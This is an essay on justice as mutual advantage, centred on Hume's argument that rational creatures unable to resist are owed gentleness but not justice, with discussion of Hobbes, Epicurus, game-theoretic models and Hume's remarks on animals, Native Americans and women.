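# Justice as mutual advantage and its exclusion of beings without power to resist

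## What does it mean to base justice on mutual advantage?

Justice as mutual advantage is the view that rules of justice are those that leave each participant better off than having no such rules, and that this is why they bind. Versions of it go back to ancient Greece. The Scottish philosopher David Hume worked out a classic account in the eighteenth century, and more recently David Gauthier and Peter Vanderschraaf have rebuilt the view using rational choice and game theory. Part of its appeal is that it assumes only that people have interests and can see that some rules serve them. It doesn't require a divine lawgiver or people who love strangers. The view has a persistent difficulty with those who have nothing to offer. If the rules exist because everyone gains from them, it is unclear what claim a newborn or a person with a severe disability from birth has on everyone else.

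In *Hume's theory of justice and Vanderschraaf's Vulnerability Objection*, the economist Robert Sugden (2019) recounts how Vanderschraaf takes up two questions he traces to Plato, what justice is and why anyone should be just. Vanderschraaf answers that justice consists of the mutually advantageous arrangements of one's society, and that people have good reason to obey them because doing so serves their own ends, given that others will obey too.

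### The two farmers

The standard illustration comes from Book III of Hume's *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Two neighbours have corn that ripens a day apart. Both would profit if they worked together on one field today and on the other tomorrow, but neither cares about his neighbour. The farmer whose corn ripens later expects no help in return if he helps today, since his neighbour's corn will already be harvested. So he does not help, neither does his neighbour, and both lose their harvests "for want of mutual confidence and security".

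Suppose a field yields 10 sacks when two people reap it and 4 when its owner reaps alone, and that a day's work on someone else's field takes effort that the worker counts as a loss of 2 sacks. Without any arrangement, each farmer ends with 4. This is the *baseline*, the situation without rules or agreement from which one measures each party's gain. If both help, each ends with 8. The additional 4 apiece are the *cooperative surplus*, what people gain together by keeping the rules. But a farmer who has already received help does better that year by staying at home (10) than by returning the favour (8), and his neighbour, who would then end with 2, can foresee this.

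Hume thought it hopeless to cure this by making farmers kinder, and proposed redirecting their self-interest instead. People invent the promise, a form of words that no one can break without losing everyone's trust from then on. On the numbers above, a farmer who cheats saves 2 sacks once but loses 4 at every later harvest, so he does better to keep his promise as long as each year brings a better than one-in-three chance of another harvest together. He needs no affection for his neighbour to reason this way, but he must expect the neighbour to still have something worth getting next year.

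### Conventions

Promises are useful only where people already keep them, so Hume needs something more basic. He calls it a *convention*, a regularity that everyone keeps, expects others to keep, and prefers to keep as long as others do. Two men can row a boat together by convention without promising each other anything. Hume thought that languages and money developed this way, and that so did the rule that people leave one another's possessions alone, which took hold slowly as they learned how breaking it harmed them.

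Sugden restates the idea with the help of the philosopher David Lewis, who gave a game-theoretic analysis of convention in 1969. A regularity is a Humean convention when four things are true:

1. Everyone conforms to it.
2. Everyone expects everyone else to conform.
3. Everyone prefers to conform if everyone else does.
4. Everyone prefers the state in which all conform to the state in which there is no rule.

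These facts must also be common knowledge, meaning roughly that each person has reason to believe them, has reason to believe that the others do, and so on.

A regularity is stable when everyone conforms to it, expects others to conform, and prefers to conform if others do, since nobody gains by departing from it alone. But these conditions don't ensure that it benefits anyone. A village might hand over a tenth of its grain to raiders every autumn because each household expects the others to do so and none wants to be the only one to refuse. For a convention to be mutually advantageous, everyone must also prefer the rule to having none. Sugden takes this requirement from Hume's remark that every individual must find himself a gainer "on ballancing the account".

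The mutual advantage comes from the whole system of rules, and a single just act can leave people worse off. Hume's example is a good man who restores a great fortune to a miser or a seditious bigot. The public suffers, and the man may ruin himself by such honesty. But he still gains, like everyone else, from living under general rules that make possession secure.

How much the requirement rules out depends on how bad life would be without the rule, and authors differ on this. Hume wrote that without justice, society would dissolve into a solitary condition worse than the worst anyone could suffer within society, although he also called the state of nature a philosophical fiction. Sugden describes Vanderschraaf's baseline as a free-for-all in which each person tries to gain at the others' expense, unrestrained even by prudence. Compared with either condition, almost any order counts as an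 advantage to everybody. Paying tribute to the raiders, for example, leaves the villagers worse off than if no raiders came, but better off than if the raiders plundered them.

### What Hume meant by "justice"

The claim that justice rests on convention draws on a contrast between two kinds of virtue. In *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*, the opening section of Book III of the *Treatise*, Hume argues that morality influences what people do, that reason alone never could, and that moral distinctions must therefore come from sentiment. He then argues that an action is virtuous because of its motive. That motive cannot simply be the wish to act virtuously, because something must already make the action virtuous. The motive is easy to find for the *natural virtues*. A father looks after his child out of affection, and people blame a neglectful father for lacking a feeling that parents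 ordinarily have.

Repaying a loan is harder to explain. Hume asks what could move someone to return the money before any convention about property existed, and he rejects three possible motives. Unrestrained self-love is the source of injustice and violence, so it can hardly be the original motive for honesty. Concern for the public is too remote from what people think about when they pay their debts, and it would give no reason to repay a secret loan. Kindness to the lender cannot explain repaying an enemy, or a miser who will never use the money. Hume finds no natural motive for repayment and concludes that justice is an *artificial virtue*, one that depends on a human convention. He still considers justice natural in another sense, and not arbitrary, because human beings are an inventive species and this invention is both obvious and necessary.

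Hume explains justice by sympathy as well as advantage. People first adopt the rules out of interest, which Hume calls the natural obligation to justice. In a large society, it becomes hard for each person to see their stake in any one honest act. But people still disapprove of injustice because they sympathise with those it hurts, and this sympathy gives rise to what Hume calls the moral obligation.

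"Justice" also covers less in Hume than it does today. He has three rules of justice: stable possession, transfer by consent, and the keeping of promises. These don't include relief of the poor, yet he writes that a rich man has a moral obligation to give part of what he does not need to people in want. Sugden argues that for Hume a father's duty to care for his children was just as strict as the duty to repay a debt, and that the two differ only in what causes the feeling of obligation. That is an interpretation, but it fits the text, so a being outside justice in Hume's sense is not automatically outside morality.

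Hume says that the three rules are worth having only under certain conditions, which later philosophers call the *circumstances of justice*. These are that people are selfish, or generous only towards a few, and that goods are scarce and easy to take. If everyone cared for strangers as much as for themselves, or if every good were as plentiful as air, nobody would have any reason to distinguish their own property from other people's, and the rules would become useless and lapse. In 1751 he applied the same reasoning to rational creatures too weak to resist the people around them.

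### Glaucon, Epicurus and Hobbes

The suspicion that rules of this kind hold only among rough equals is much older than Hume. In Plato's *Republic*, Socrates' companion Glaucon presents a theory that he does not believe and wants to hear refuted. According to this theory, doing wrong is good for the wrongdoer and suffering wrong is bad, but the harm of suffering it exceeds the profit of doing it. People who have experienced both, and who lack the power to do wrong without suffering it, therefore agree to give up both and call the terms of their agreement justice. A man with the power to do wrong safely would be mad to join. Glaucon supports this with a story about a shepherd who finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to seduce the queen, kill the king and take the throne. In this theory, the strong man chooses to stand outside justice, and everyone weaker than he is loses its protection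 against him.

For Epicurus, in *Principal Doctrines*, justice is likewise an agreement neither to inflict nor to suffer harm. There is neither justice nor injustice among animals that cannot make such agreements with one another, or among tribes that could not or would not make them. Asmis (2024), in *The Social Contract in Epicureanism*, takes him to mean that nothing was just or unjust before people made compacts. Epicurus requires the ability and willingness to agree, not strength, so a weak creature that could talk might qualify. Asmis also notes that the Roman poet Lucretius, a follower of Epicurus, wrote of compacts to pity the weak. Those who can make agreements may therefore decide to protect those who are weaker, but the protection depends on that decision.

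Thomas Hobbes made power central to his account. In *Of the Natural Condition of Mankind*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that people are by nature nearly equal because "the weakest has strength enough to kill the strongest", by a secret plot or by joining with others in the same danger. Since anyone may hope to win what he wants and nobody is safe, people without a common power over them live in a state of war, in which nothing is just or unjust. Fear of death and the desire for a comfortable life then incline them towards terms of peace.

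Hobbes saw that the argument reverses without equality. In *Of the Kingdome of God by Nature*, a later chapter of *Leviathan*, he writes that everyone by nature had a right to everything, including a right to rule everyone else. People laid that right aside because none of them could enforce it. If one man had had irresistible power, he would have had no reason to lay it aside and might have ruled the others at his own discretion. Hobbes applied this reasoning to God, whose right to rule and afflict human beings he derived from omnipotence and expressly not from having created them, but it does not depend on the ruler being divine or good.

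### Power to benefit and power to harm

Hume's farmer is included under the rules because he can help others, and Hobbes's assassin because he can harm them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, parties to this kind of contract must be able to contribute to what people produce together, "or at least to threaten to destabilize it", because each party has to gain from including the others. The entry cites a 1988 passage in which the philosopher Jan Narveson named the two corresponding motives for accepting morality: people are vulnerable to one another's depredations, and they can all benefit from cooperation.

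Power to benefit is the ability to raise someone above the baseline, and power to harm is the ability to push him below it. A farmer whose neighbour stays at home still has his 4 sacks, but he has none if the neighbour burns his corn. The raiders in the earlier example have only the power to harm. They grow no grain, but the village still has a reason to come to terms with them, which fits John Rawls's phrase "to each according to his threat advantage".

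The two powers are easy to confuse, partly because what counts as a contribution depends on the baseline. Vanderschraaf defines the *vulnerable* as those who cannot add to the cooperative surplus by their own efforts, and he has in mind infants, old people with dementia and people with severe disabilities from birth. Read literally, that definition also covers the raiders, unless leaving people alone counts as a contribution. It would count if the baseline were a free-for-all, where restraint makes others better off, but not if the baseline were peace.

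If justice rests on mutual advantage, being useful to others is not enough to be owed justice. An ox is very useful to a farmer, but the farmer does not bargain with it, because he can take its work without its agreement. A neighbour who helps the farmer gets something in return because the neighbour can refuse.

Both powers also depend on what other people can do, so someone can lose them without changing at all. If a farmer hires a crew of reapers, his neighbour's labour no longer adds anything to the harvest, though the neighbour can still burn down the barn. If the farmer also posts guards, neither of Narveson's motives gives him a reason to keep an agreement with the neighbour, even though the neighbour is as strong and as willing to work as before.

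## What did Hume say is owed to creatures who cannot resist?

In *Of Justice*, the third section of *An Enquiry concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), Hume imagines a species that lives among humans and can reason but is far too weak to resist them. He concludes that humans would owe these creatures gentle treatment but not justice. The passage follows a series of thought experiments in which Hume defends the broader claim that public utility is the sole origin of justice.

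### One condition at a time

Hume changes one feature of human life, keeps the rest the same, and asks whether rules of property would still be useful. He first removes scarcity, as he had in the *Treatise*. He also considers a country with more land than its inhabitants can use but very little water, where people may establish property in water but not in land.

Hume then imagines people whose generosity has no limits, who would not need deeds, promises or boundary stones. Marriage comes close to this, so the law treats husband and wife as sharing their possessions. Religious enthusiasts have often tried to hold all goods in common, and Hume says they went back to private property once their selfishness returned.

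Finally, Hume imagines cases where society has broken down. After a shipwreck, people may seize whatever will save them, no matter who owned it before. A good man who falls among ruffians, out of reach of any law, may arm himself with whatever sword he finds, because respecting property would no longer protect him or anybody else. War suspends justice between the warring parties for the same reason. Hume concludes from all these cases that if you make justice totally useless, you "totally destroy its essence" and suspend its obligation.

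That rule goes further than the examples require. They make it plausible that people in such conditions would not bother with rules of justice, but they don't show that nothing those people did could be unjust. Estlund (2016), in *What Is Circumstantial About Justice?*, argues that justice might still apply among morally flawless people, because conditions in which nobody needs norms of justice may differ from conditions in which justice has no application. For instance, a perfectly loving family might have no use for rules about dividing an inheritance, but one division could still be fairer than another. Hume cannot make this distinction, because on his account justice is only the rules that people have a use for. Anyone who thinks there is more to justice than that can reject his argument at this point, before it gets to powerless creatures.

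### The argument about the creatures

The next case changes the balance of power. Hume supposes a species "intermingled with men" whose members are rational, but so inferior in strength of body and mind that they are "incapable of all resistance". However badly humans provoked them, they could never make humans feel the effects of their resentment. One can reconstruct his argument in six steps:

1. Rules of justice bind people only where the rules are useful to the public, meaning the members of a society.
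2. A society requires some degree of equality between its members.
3. The creatures are rational, but they cannot resist humans or make them suffer for any injury.
4. So humans and the creatures do not form a society. One side commands and the other obeys. (From 2 and 3.)
5. Humans never suffer any inconvenience from using their power over the creatures, so rules restraining that power would be useless to them. (From 3.)
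6. So humans are under no restraint of justice towards the creatures, and the creatures have no rights or property that humans must respect. (From 1, 4 and 5.)

Hume also says that "the laws of humanity" would bind people to treat the creatures gently. This obligation rests on what he calls humanity, the natural concern for others' suffering and happiness, rather than on the six steps. That concern does not depend on a convention or on getting anything in return.

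The second step matters because the creatures' case differs from the earlier ones, in which justice was useless to everybody. Nobody in a world of plenty loses anything by lacking property rights, and the good man among ruffians gains nothing by respecting them. The creatures, however, would gain a great deal from a rule that protected their possessions, and the rule would be useless only to the humans. If the public included the creatures, the rule might well have public utility, and the first step would not exclude them.

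Hume therefore has to place these creatures outside the public, which he does by saying that human dealings with them "could not be called society". This seems partly a decision about how to use the word "society". The creatures reason, live among people and obey their orders, so one could just as well say that they belong to a very unequal society. Zagorac (2015), in *Hume's Humanity and the Protection of the Vulnerable*, describes them as at best members of a "quasi-society", a distinction she takes from the philosopher Annette Baier.

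If justice rests on mutual advantage, the argument doesn't need the word "society". A Humean convention requires everyone to prefer the rule to having no rule, and the humans in this case don't, so the exclusion follows from the fifth step alone. This supports Hume's conclusion more securely, although someone who finds the conclusion unacceptable could take it as a reason to reject the whole view.

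### What the creatures have and lack

Hume makes the creatures rational, so they cannot be excluded from justice for failing to understand rules. Epicurus might have included them, since they could make agreements. But they lack the power of Hobbes's assassin, because they are too inferior in mind to outwit humans and their whole species is too weak for combining to help.

The creatures can resent what people do to them but cannot make people feel the effects of that resentment. Cruise (2020), in *The Elements of a Humean Theory of Justice*, sets out an objection that he traces to Thomas Reid, an early critic of Hume. To resent an injury is to think it unjust, so resentment seems to presuppose justice, and Hume cannot use it to explain when justice arises. The objection is awkward for Hume because in *Of the origin of justice and property*, a section of the *Treatise*, he had accused other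 writers of "a very gross fallacy" for using words like *property* and *right* before explaining where justice comes from. But he can answer it if resentment here means only the anger that makes an injured creature strike back. That meaning is enough for his argument, since people's reason for restraint would be the harm they might suffer, whether or not the creatures thought their treatment unjust.

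Hume writes that human permission would be "the only tenure" by which the creatures held their possessions. They could keep something only until a human wanted it, whereas a tenant with a lease can keep his house against the landlord's wishes until the lease runs out. The passage is consistent with the creatures having rules of property among themselves, since they are roughly equal to one another, but any human could override those rules. The creatures would not owe humans justice either, so one that hid food from its lord would commit no injustice, just as the good man commits none when he takes a ruffian's sword.

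Hume says that people would be "bound" by a duty to treat these creatures gently. This duty limits how people may use their power but gives the creatures no claim on how they use it, so the creatures' protection depends on human kindness.

### How much resistance is enough?

Hume's creatures cannot resist at all. A simple repeated game suggests that a little resistance would not be enough to bring them under the protection of justice. The game and its numbers are a reconstruction and do not come from Hume.

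Suppose a strong party and a weak party meet repeatedly. In each round, the strong party either restrains itself or takes what the weak party has. It gets 3 when both restrain themselves, and 4 when it takes while the weak party is still restrained. Once the strong party has taken, the weak party resists in every later round, and the strong party gets P each time. The more damage the weak party can do, the lower P is. If the weak party can do no damage, P is 4, because the strong party just keeps taking.

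Whether restraint pays depends on how much the strong party cares about the future. Let *w* be the weight it puts on the next round compared with the present one. This is a number from 0 to just under 1, and it reflects both the strong party's patience and the chance that there will be another round. Permanent restraint is worth 3 + 3*w* + 3*w*² and so on, which adds up to 3/(1 − *w*). Taking now is worth 4, followed by P in every later round, which adds up to 4 + P*w*/(1 − *w*). For any P below 4, restraint is at least as good as taking when

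*w* ≥ (4 − 3)/(4 − P).

The two farmers fit the same formula, with (10 − 8)/(10 − 4) giving their one-in-three threshold.

| P (strong party's payoff once the weak party resists) | Weight on the next round needed for restraint |
|---|---|
| 1 | At least 1/3 |
| 2.5 | At least 2/3 |
| 3 | 1, which is out of reach |
| 4 (Hume's creatures) | No weight is enough |

Restraint therefore fails well before the weak party becomes helpless. Suppose P is 3.5. The weak party can then take half a point from the strong party in every round forever, so its resentment has effects. But the strong party still prefers 3.5 with resistance to 3 with restraint, so the threat does not deter it. If Hume's argument works, it also excludes beings who can fight back, as long as they cannot fight back hard enough. An impatient strong party is even harder to deter. If it counts the next round half as much as this one,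 restraint fails once P exceeds 2.

The formula does not include the weak party's losses. A strong party that reasons this way has the same incentive to take whether doing so would inconvenience the weak party or ruin it, unless the prospect of ruin would make the weak party fight harder.

The formula also favors the weak party by assuming that it will carry out its threat. The weak party would often lose more by fighting than by giving in, and a strong party that knew this might expect it to give in. Resentment makes the threat more believable, because a creature that strikes back when provoked, even when this harms it more than giving in would, is harder to exploit than one that weighs its losses first.

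Creatures can also lower P without striking back. Later in the same section, Hume argues that people should keep what they produce because this encourages them to be industrious. If humans always seized the creatures' crops, the creatures might stop planting, which would leave the humans worse off without any fight. Hume rules out this possibility by stipulating "absolute command" on one side and "servile obedience" on the other. Where command is less than absolute, the ability to stop work is a form of resistance.

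### Is rough equality a separate condition?

Cruise recounts that Rawls popularised the term *circumstances of justice* and wrote that his account largely follows Hume's. The standard list contains moderate scarcity, limited generosity and, in some versions, rough equality of power. Philosophers disagree most about the last.

The *Treatise* does not discuss what is owed to creatures who cannot resist. Hume writes that justice originates "only" from people's selfishness and limited generosity, along with the scarcity of goods. He does mention unequal power when he describes parents governing their children by superior strength and wisdom. But he says that natural affection restrains the parents, and he does not ask what would happen without it.

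Zagorac thinks rough equality is implicit in the *Treatise* and clearer in the *Enquiry*, and the text supports her. In the *Treatise*, each person leaves others' goods alone because this serves his own interest, provided they do the same for him. Possessions need protection because they are "expos'd to the violence of others". In both remarks, Hume assumes that people can hurt one another. In the *Enquiry*, he asks what would follow if only one side could hurt the other.

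Sugden bases his interpretation on the *Treatise*, which he considers the deeper work, although Hume asked readers to treat the later *Enquiry* as the definitive statement of his principles. But the difficulty remains without the *Enquiry*. People with absolute power over the creatures would still not prefer a common rule to none, so no convention, as Sugden defines it, could cover both groups.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gives equality a more prominent place in *Laws and Morals*, a chapter of *The Concept of Law* (1961). He lists five truisms about human beings and their world that explain why any lasting society needs certain rules. One is "approximate equality", the fact that no individual is powerful enough to dominate the others for more than a short time without help. Hart thinks this fact, more than any other, makes the need for mutual forbearance obvious.

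Hart's equality holds between individuals, while Hume's creatures are weak as a group. A ruler who needs allies has a reason to keep rules with them, but this gives none of them a reason to keep rules with the people they jointly rule. A dominant group could therefore satisfy Hart's condition among its own members and still have the same power over everyone else that Hume's humans have over the creatures.

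Vanderschraaf (2006) argues in *The circumstances of justice* that the standard conditions are neither necessary nor sufficient for justice. All of them can hold in a Hobbesian state of nature, where there is no justice between the parties. He replaces them with two conditions from game theory. First, the parties must face a choice between several stable outcomes over which their interests conflict, each of which leaves at least some of them with less than their greatest payoff. An outcome is stable if anyone who departed from it alone would do worse. Second, it must be common knowledge that the parties are rational and that each does her part in a stable outcome where nobody gets her greatest payoff. In his view, justice requires everyone to give something up so that others can have more of what they need and want.

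Neither condition refers to strength, but Hume's creatures still fall outside justice. In the game above, with P at 4, the strong party gets 4 by taking, whatever the creatures do, and at most 3 by holding back, so in every stable outcome it gets its greatest payoff and gives nothing up. One weakness of the second condition is that the parties must already be keeping a rule of the right kind, which makes it better suited to identifying where justice exists than to explaining why it arises. Vanderschraaf returned to the circumstances of justice in a later book, *Strategic Justice*, where he claims to understand them as Hume did. Weithman (2021), in *Justice & its motives*, argues that Vanderschraaf takes them to be a different kind of condition.

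Replying to the political philosophers Brian Barry and Martha Nussbaum, Hope (2010) denies that Hume builds mutual advantage into the circumstances of justice. According to Zagorac, Hope takes rough equality to highlight how far human agents depend on one another, and thinks that Hume's word "species" rules out so great an imbalance between human beings. But in the next paragraph Hume compares the case with the treatment of Native Americans and women as well as animals, so he evidently thought it relevant to relations between people. Even on Hope's reading, humans are safe from exclusion only while they are the strongest species around. Zagorac cites Barry's remark that humans could be in the creatures' position if they met a species with advanced technology.

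Hume's theory already requires that each side do better by keeping the rules than by breaking them. Equality of power seems to be a rough sign that this requirement is met, rather than a further condition. The requirement can be met even when one party is much weaker. When P is 1, a reasonably patient strong party has good reason to restrain itself even if it would win every fight.

### From solitary beings to nations

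Shortly after discussing the powerless creatures, Hume imagines people who do not need one another. Each can survive and reproduce alone, and nature has cut them off from all contact. He thinks such a solitary being would be as incapable of justice as of conversation, because restraint towards others would serve no purpose.

Cruise takes this case as evidence that most commentators have misread the passage about the creatures. Hume usually identifies a condition of justice by showing that justice lapses at both extremes, as it does in abundance and in famine. Here the extremes are the creatures, who depend completely on humans, and the solitary beings, who depend on nobody. Cruise concludes that justice requires interdependence, which lies between these extremes, rather than equal strength. He adds that Hume likens the creatures to animals, many of which are stronger than people.

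The pairing is persuasive, but the account of the creatures is less so. Cruise holds that only the creatures could benefit from dealing with humans, yet Hume's humans benefit too, since they take whatever they covet and the creatures obey their orders. Humans might even come to depend on the creatures' labour. On Hume's reasoning they would still owe the creatures no justice as long as the creatures could not withhold that labour, because interdependence gives the strong a reason for restraint only if the weak can refuse. The strength of animals doesn't settle the question either, because Hume speaks of strength of body and mind together, and people control horses and oxen mostly by skill.

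Hume first imagines people with no ties to one another, then adds ties one at a time. Once men and women need each other, families form and adopt the rules they need to hold together, without applying them to anyone else. When several families unite into one society, the rules extend to everyone in it but no further, because they would be useless outside it. If separate societies deal with one another for mutual convenience and advantage, the boundaries of justice widen again, in proportion to "the largeness of men's views" and the strength of their connections.

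This growth depends on what people notice as well as on the dealings themselves. People may go on treating outsiders as beyond justice long after they would gain from keeping rules with them, and experience can correct this mistake. But if one side really would gain nothing from the rules, experience gives it no reason to extend them.

The obligations that form in this way also vary in strength. Cruise quotes a later passage of the *Enquiry* in which Hume says that justice is useful between nations but less necessary than between individuals, and that "the moral obligation holds proportion with the usefulness". A state may therefore break a treaty in an emergency that would not excuse a private person for breaking a promise. By the same reasoning, if one people came to need another less and less, its obligations of justice to them would weaken long before the other people became as helpless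 as Hume's creatures.

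## Did Hume's theory exclude animals, Native Americans and women?

After his argument about the weak creatures, Hume discusses three real groups in one short paragraph. He says that animals are in the creatures' position. He says only that Europeans were tempted to imagine Native Americans in the same position. He adds that men in many nations enslave women, but that women can usually win a share in the rights of society. So animals are the only group whose exclusion he clearly endorses.

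Whether Hume's theory excludes Native Americans and women depends on why the weak creatures lack justice. One answer is that they have no power, and another is that rules protecting them would not be useful to society. Some readers think the passage concerns only property, in which case it would not apply to other wrongs. Others think Hume is explaining when people come to feel bound by justice, not defining who deserves it.

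### Animals

Hume writes, "This is plainly the situation of men, with regard to animals", and leaves it to others to decide how far animals can reason. His argument doesn't depend on the answer, because his imaginary creatures are rational and still have no rights. Proof that a horse could reason would not help the horse gain rights unless its reasoning made it harder to control.

Hume's word "plainly" is too strong if he means that animals cannot resist at all. Bulls gore people, and Hume wrote in the *Treatise* that animals act to preserve themselves and avoid pain. According to Zagorac, Arthur Kuflik suggests in *Hume on Justice to Animals, Indians and Women* (Hume Studies, 1998) that Hume meant animals cannot resist effectively. That makes better sense of the passage, though it also excludes from justice creatures whose resistance is too weak to deter anyone.

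In *Assimetrias de poder e fronteiras da justiça na filosofia de Hume*, Limongi (2025) offers a milder interpretation. She points out that Hume is discussing rules of property, so he need not be denying animals a right to life or a right not to suffer. She thinks that as people grow more sensitive to animal suffering, they may well make rules of justice that protect animals, although animals could never impose such rules on people.

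Hume's passage is hard to confine to property. He says the weak creatures could not possess "any right or property" against their lords. A few paragraphs earlier, he writes that when the law punishes a criminal "in his goods and person", it suspends the ordinary rules of justice towards him. So those rules must normally protect his body as well as his belongings. Hume also calls the violence of war a suspension of justice, and war involves killing as well as plunder. So if animals are outside justice, killing one does it no injustice. Killing it may still be wrong, because the duty of gentle usage covers animals. To that extent, Limongi is right that other wrongs remain.

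### Native Americans

Writing about Native Americans, Hume asserts in his own voice that "civilized Europeans" were greatly superior to "barbarous Indians". He then says this superiority "tempted us to imagine ourselves on the same footing" with them as with animals, and that Europeans threw off all restraints of justice, "and even of humanity", in how they treated them.

Limongi stresses that Hume presents the comparison with animals as an opinion of Europeans, including himself, but does not endorse it. She adds that by Hume's standards of civilisation, Europeans became the barbarians when they relied on violence instead of law. Hume doesn't go that far, but he does criticise the Europeans. People owe humane treatment even to animals, so the Europeans acted wrongly whether or not they owed Native Americans justice.

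It is hard to say whether, on Hume's theory, Europeans owed Native Americans justice. His words "tempted" and "imagine" both suggest that the Europeans made a mistake, and they could hardly throw off a restraint that never applied to them. But Hume doesn't explain what the mistake was. Sugden finds him clearly uncomfortable with the case and thinks it difficult to know how he would have supported a charge of injustice as well as inhumanity.

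If power alone determines who is owed justice, the Europeans' mistake was to underestimate Native American strength. This would have been an error in 1751, when the Iroquois Confederacy was still strong enough that Britain and France both wanted it as an ally. But once Europeans had destroyed a nation's ability to resist, they would have owed it no justice, and acting on their false belief would have made it true.

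If usefulness to society determines whether justice is owed, the Europeans failed to see what both sides could gain from trade and secure possession. This reading fits better with Hume's later remark that people extend justice as they "become acquainted with the extensive utility of that virtue". People can only become acquainted with a usefulness that already exists, so an obligation could hold before anyone recognised it. But the usefulness may not have existed, since settlers who wanted land more than trade might have gained most by removing the people who lived on it.

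Hume never says that Native Americans were owed justice simply because they were human. An appeal to their reason would not have been enough, since the weak creatures he imagines are rational too. He also asserts that Europeans were superior, but it is unclear how lasting he thought this inequality was. Limongi acknowledges that some of his remarks suggest a permanent limit on which peoples could join civilised society, though she thinks they don't confirm it.

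Hume had another argument that would have excused the Europeans, but he did not use it here. Earlier in the section, he says that a civilised nation at war with barbarians who observe no rules of war must stop observing them too. Justice then lapses because the enemy does not reciprocate, however strong the enemy is. In the passage on Native Americans, he mentions only European superiority. He treats the cruelty as something that power tempted Europeans to commit, not as a response to anything Native Americans did.

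### Explaining conquest and judging it

Barry (1989), in *Why Not Noah's Ark?*, suggests taking Hume's conditions for a moment as a theory of when moral constraints will actually be effective, instead of as a theory of justice. He thinks they then explain a great deal, including the killing and enslavement of defeated peoples, the near-extermination of native peoples in North America and Australia, and how humans have treated other animals. The cases that support this theory of how people act when nobody can stop them would count against a theory of what people are owed.

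Sugden also thinks that Hume is explaining something, but on his reading it is the feeling of obligation itself. He reads the *Treatise* as a work of psychology. Hume presented it that way, describing it in the subtitle as an attempt to apply "the experimental method of reasoning" to moral subjects. For Hume, people are under an obligation to do something when neglecting it displeases them in a certain way, and there is no further moral fact for philosophers to discover. Sugden compares the search for what justice "really" is to European explorers mapping the interior of Africa, and says that this way of thinking is foreign to Hume, for whom "justice" was just the customary name for some of the rules that most societies regard as obligatory.

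So Barry's suggestion allows a constraint to exist without having any effect, whereas on Sugden's account the obligation consists of people's feelings. The settlers evidently lacked those feelings towards Native Americans. Hume could still condemn them, because the feelings that matter include those of unbiased bystanders who sympathise with the victims. But bystanders disapprove of injustice because it breaks rules from which everyone benefits. If no such rules covered both settlers and Native Americans, the bystanders would seem to disapprove of cruelty, which is a breach of humanity rather than of justice. Sugden's interpretation therefore doesn't explain how the settlers were unjust.

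This reading fits the *Treatise* better than it fits this passage. In the *Enquiry*, Hume says what people would be "bound" to do for the weak creatures, and he calls men's rule over women a "severe tyranny". His theory may explain where such judgements come from, but he also makes them himself.

The American case also raises the question of why humanity failed to protect Native Americans. Levy and Peart (2004), in *Sympathy and Approbation in Hume and Smith*, say that in Hume's account people sympathise with those like themselves. If so, Europeans who saw Native Americans as barbarians would have felt less sympathy for them when they most needed it. Levy and Peart contrast this with Adam Smith's account, in which sympathy leads people towards equality. They argue that what Smith calls generosity serves the same function as Hume's justice, even where no contract is possible.

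They call the case of the weak creatures the "other rational species" problem, and take Hume to conclude that superior beings will enslave inferior ones. Hume's conclusion differs slightly, since he says the superior beings would have absolute command but also a duty to use it gently. But his remark about the settlers suggests that people with such command may ignore the duty.

### Women

Hume describes women's position as something men bring about. He writes that men in many nations have "reduced" women to slavery and "rendered" them incapable of owning property. He thinks men have enough bodily force to maintain this tyranny in every country, but only "when united".

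One can reconstruct the men's union as a convention in Sugden's sense, under which the men can treat one another justly while enslaving their wives. But women can break the union without fighting all the men at once. If enough men prefer a willing companion to a slave, they gain by granting their wives more even while other men refuse, and the union ends.

Hume credits this to women's "insinuation, address, and charms", where "address" means skill in dealing with people. Limongi observes that women resist from inside society. They share men's homes and conversation, so they can make men feel the effects of their resentment without a revolt. If power determines who is owed justice, it cannot be only physical strength. A husband may be able to take his wife's property by force, but not her goodwill, so she can withhold it.

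According to *The Humean Female* (1976), Hume admits women to the rights of society only from "humanity" and on the strength of their charms, and generally regards men as the proper owners of families. The objection about charms is serious, because a right that depends on pleasing men is insecure for any woman who does not please them, unless the rule that other women have won covers her too. But humanity does not explain the change Hume describes in this passage, because women win their share rather than receive it as a kindness. Limongi contrasts this passage with Hume's essay *Of the Rise and Progress of the Arts and Sciences*, where men in polite nations treat women with respect and gallantry but keep their authority over them.

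Hume also exaggerates how much women had won. He says they commonly share in "all the rights and privileges of society", but under the English common law of his day a wife's movable property passed to her husband at marriage. And when he uses marriage as an example of shared possessions, he does not mention which spouse controlled them.

Usefulness to society gives women a stronger claim to justice than power does. In Hume's account of how society grows, the first rules arise inside the family, which depends on both sexes, so it would be odd to leave women out of the public whose interest justifies the later rules. A law that bars women from owning property also discourages their industry, which Hume wanted property to encourage. These reasons apply even where women have not yet broken the men's alliance against them.

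Limongi reports that Kuflik and Hope find more than self-interest behind Hume's schemes of justice, and she agrees. Hume places the merit of justice in its usefulness to the public, and she takes him to think that people value society for its own sake. This is a good reason to doubt that power alone determines who is owed justice. But it doesn't extend justice to the weak creatures, because Hume leaves them out of society and considers only inconvenience to their masters.

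### Does power create a claim of justice?

Baier (1980), in *Hume on Resentment*, thinks that the passage about the weak creatures was really about women. A chapter of the *Treatise* discusses the special duties of chastity and modesty that society imposes on women so that men can know which children are theirs. Hume asks there what restraint "we" should impose on women. Baier argues that this question naturally led him to wonder whether women were parties to the conventions that imposed these duties, and so to add equality of power to the conditions of justice. This is plausible, but a conjecture about Hume's motives. Limongi gives the three cases equal weight and sees them as steps from the group hardest to include to the easiest.

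Baier also points out that the weak creatures can resent their inferior status even though they are powerless to change it. Their resentment would exist even if their masters never noticed it. If resentment is a sign that someone has been wronged, these creatures could be wronged before they have any power to do something about it.

Limongi goes further, arguing that because people catch one another's feelings by sympathy, no creature that lives among humans could be wholly unable to make its resentment felt. But feeling someone's resentment is different from suffering its effects. A master who sympathises with an angry slave may feel uneasy, but he doesn't suffer the loss he would if the slave burned down his house. Hume already assumes that the masters feel compassion for the creatures, and he still denies the creatures justice. On his account, sympathy can give the strong a reason to be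 kind or to change the rules, but it doesn't give the weak a right.

Baier thinks the most charitable reading of Hume is that the weak cannot *depend* on the conventions of the strong to protect them, although those conventions might. Children, for example, do not make the laws, but adults can agree on laws that give children rights. Zagorac likewise thinks that justice can expand to include the weak, either because they find a way to make their resentment felt or because the strong come to see a wider public interest in protecting them. Baier's reading is more defensible than Hume's own statement, but it softens his claim that the creatures could not possess any right against their lords.

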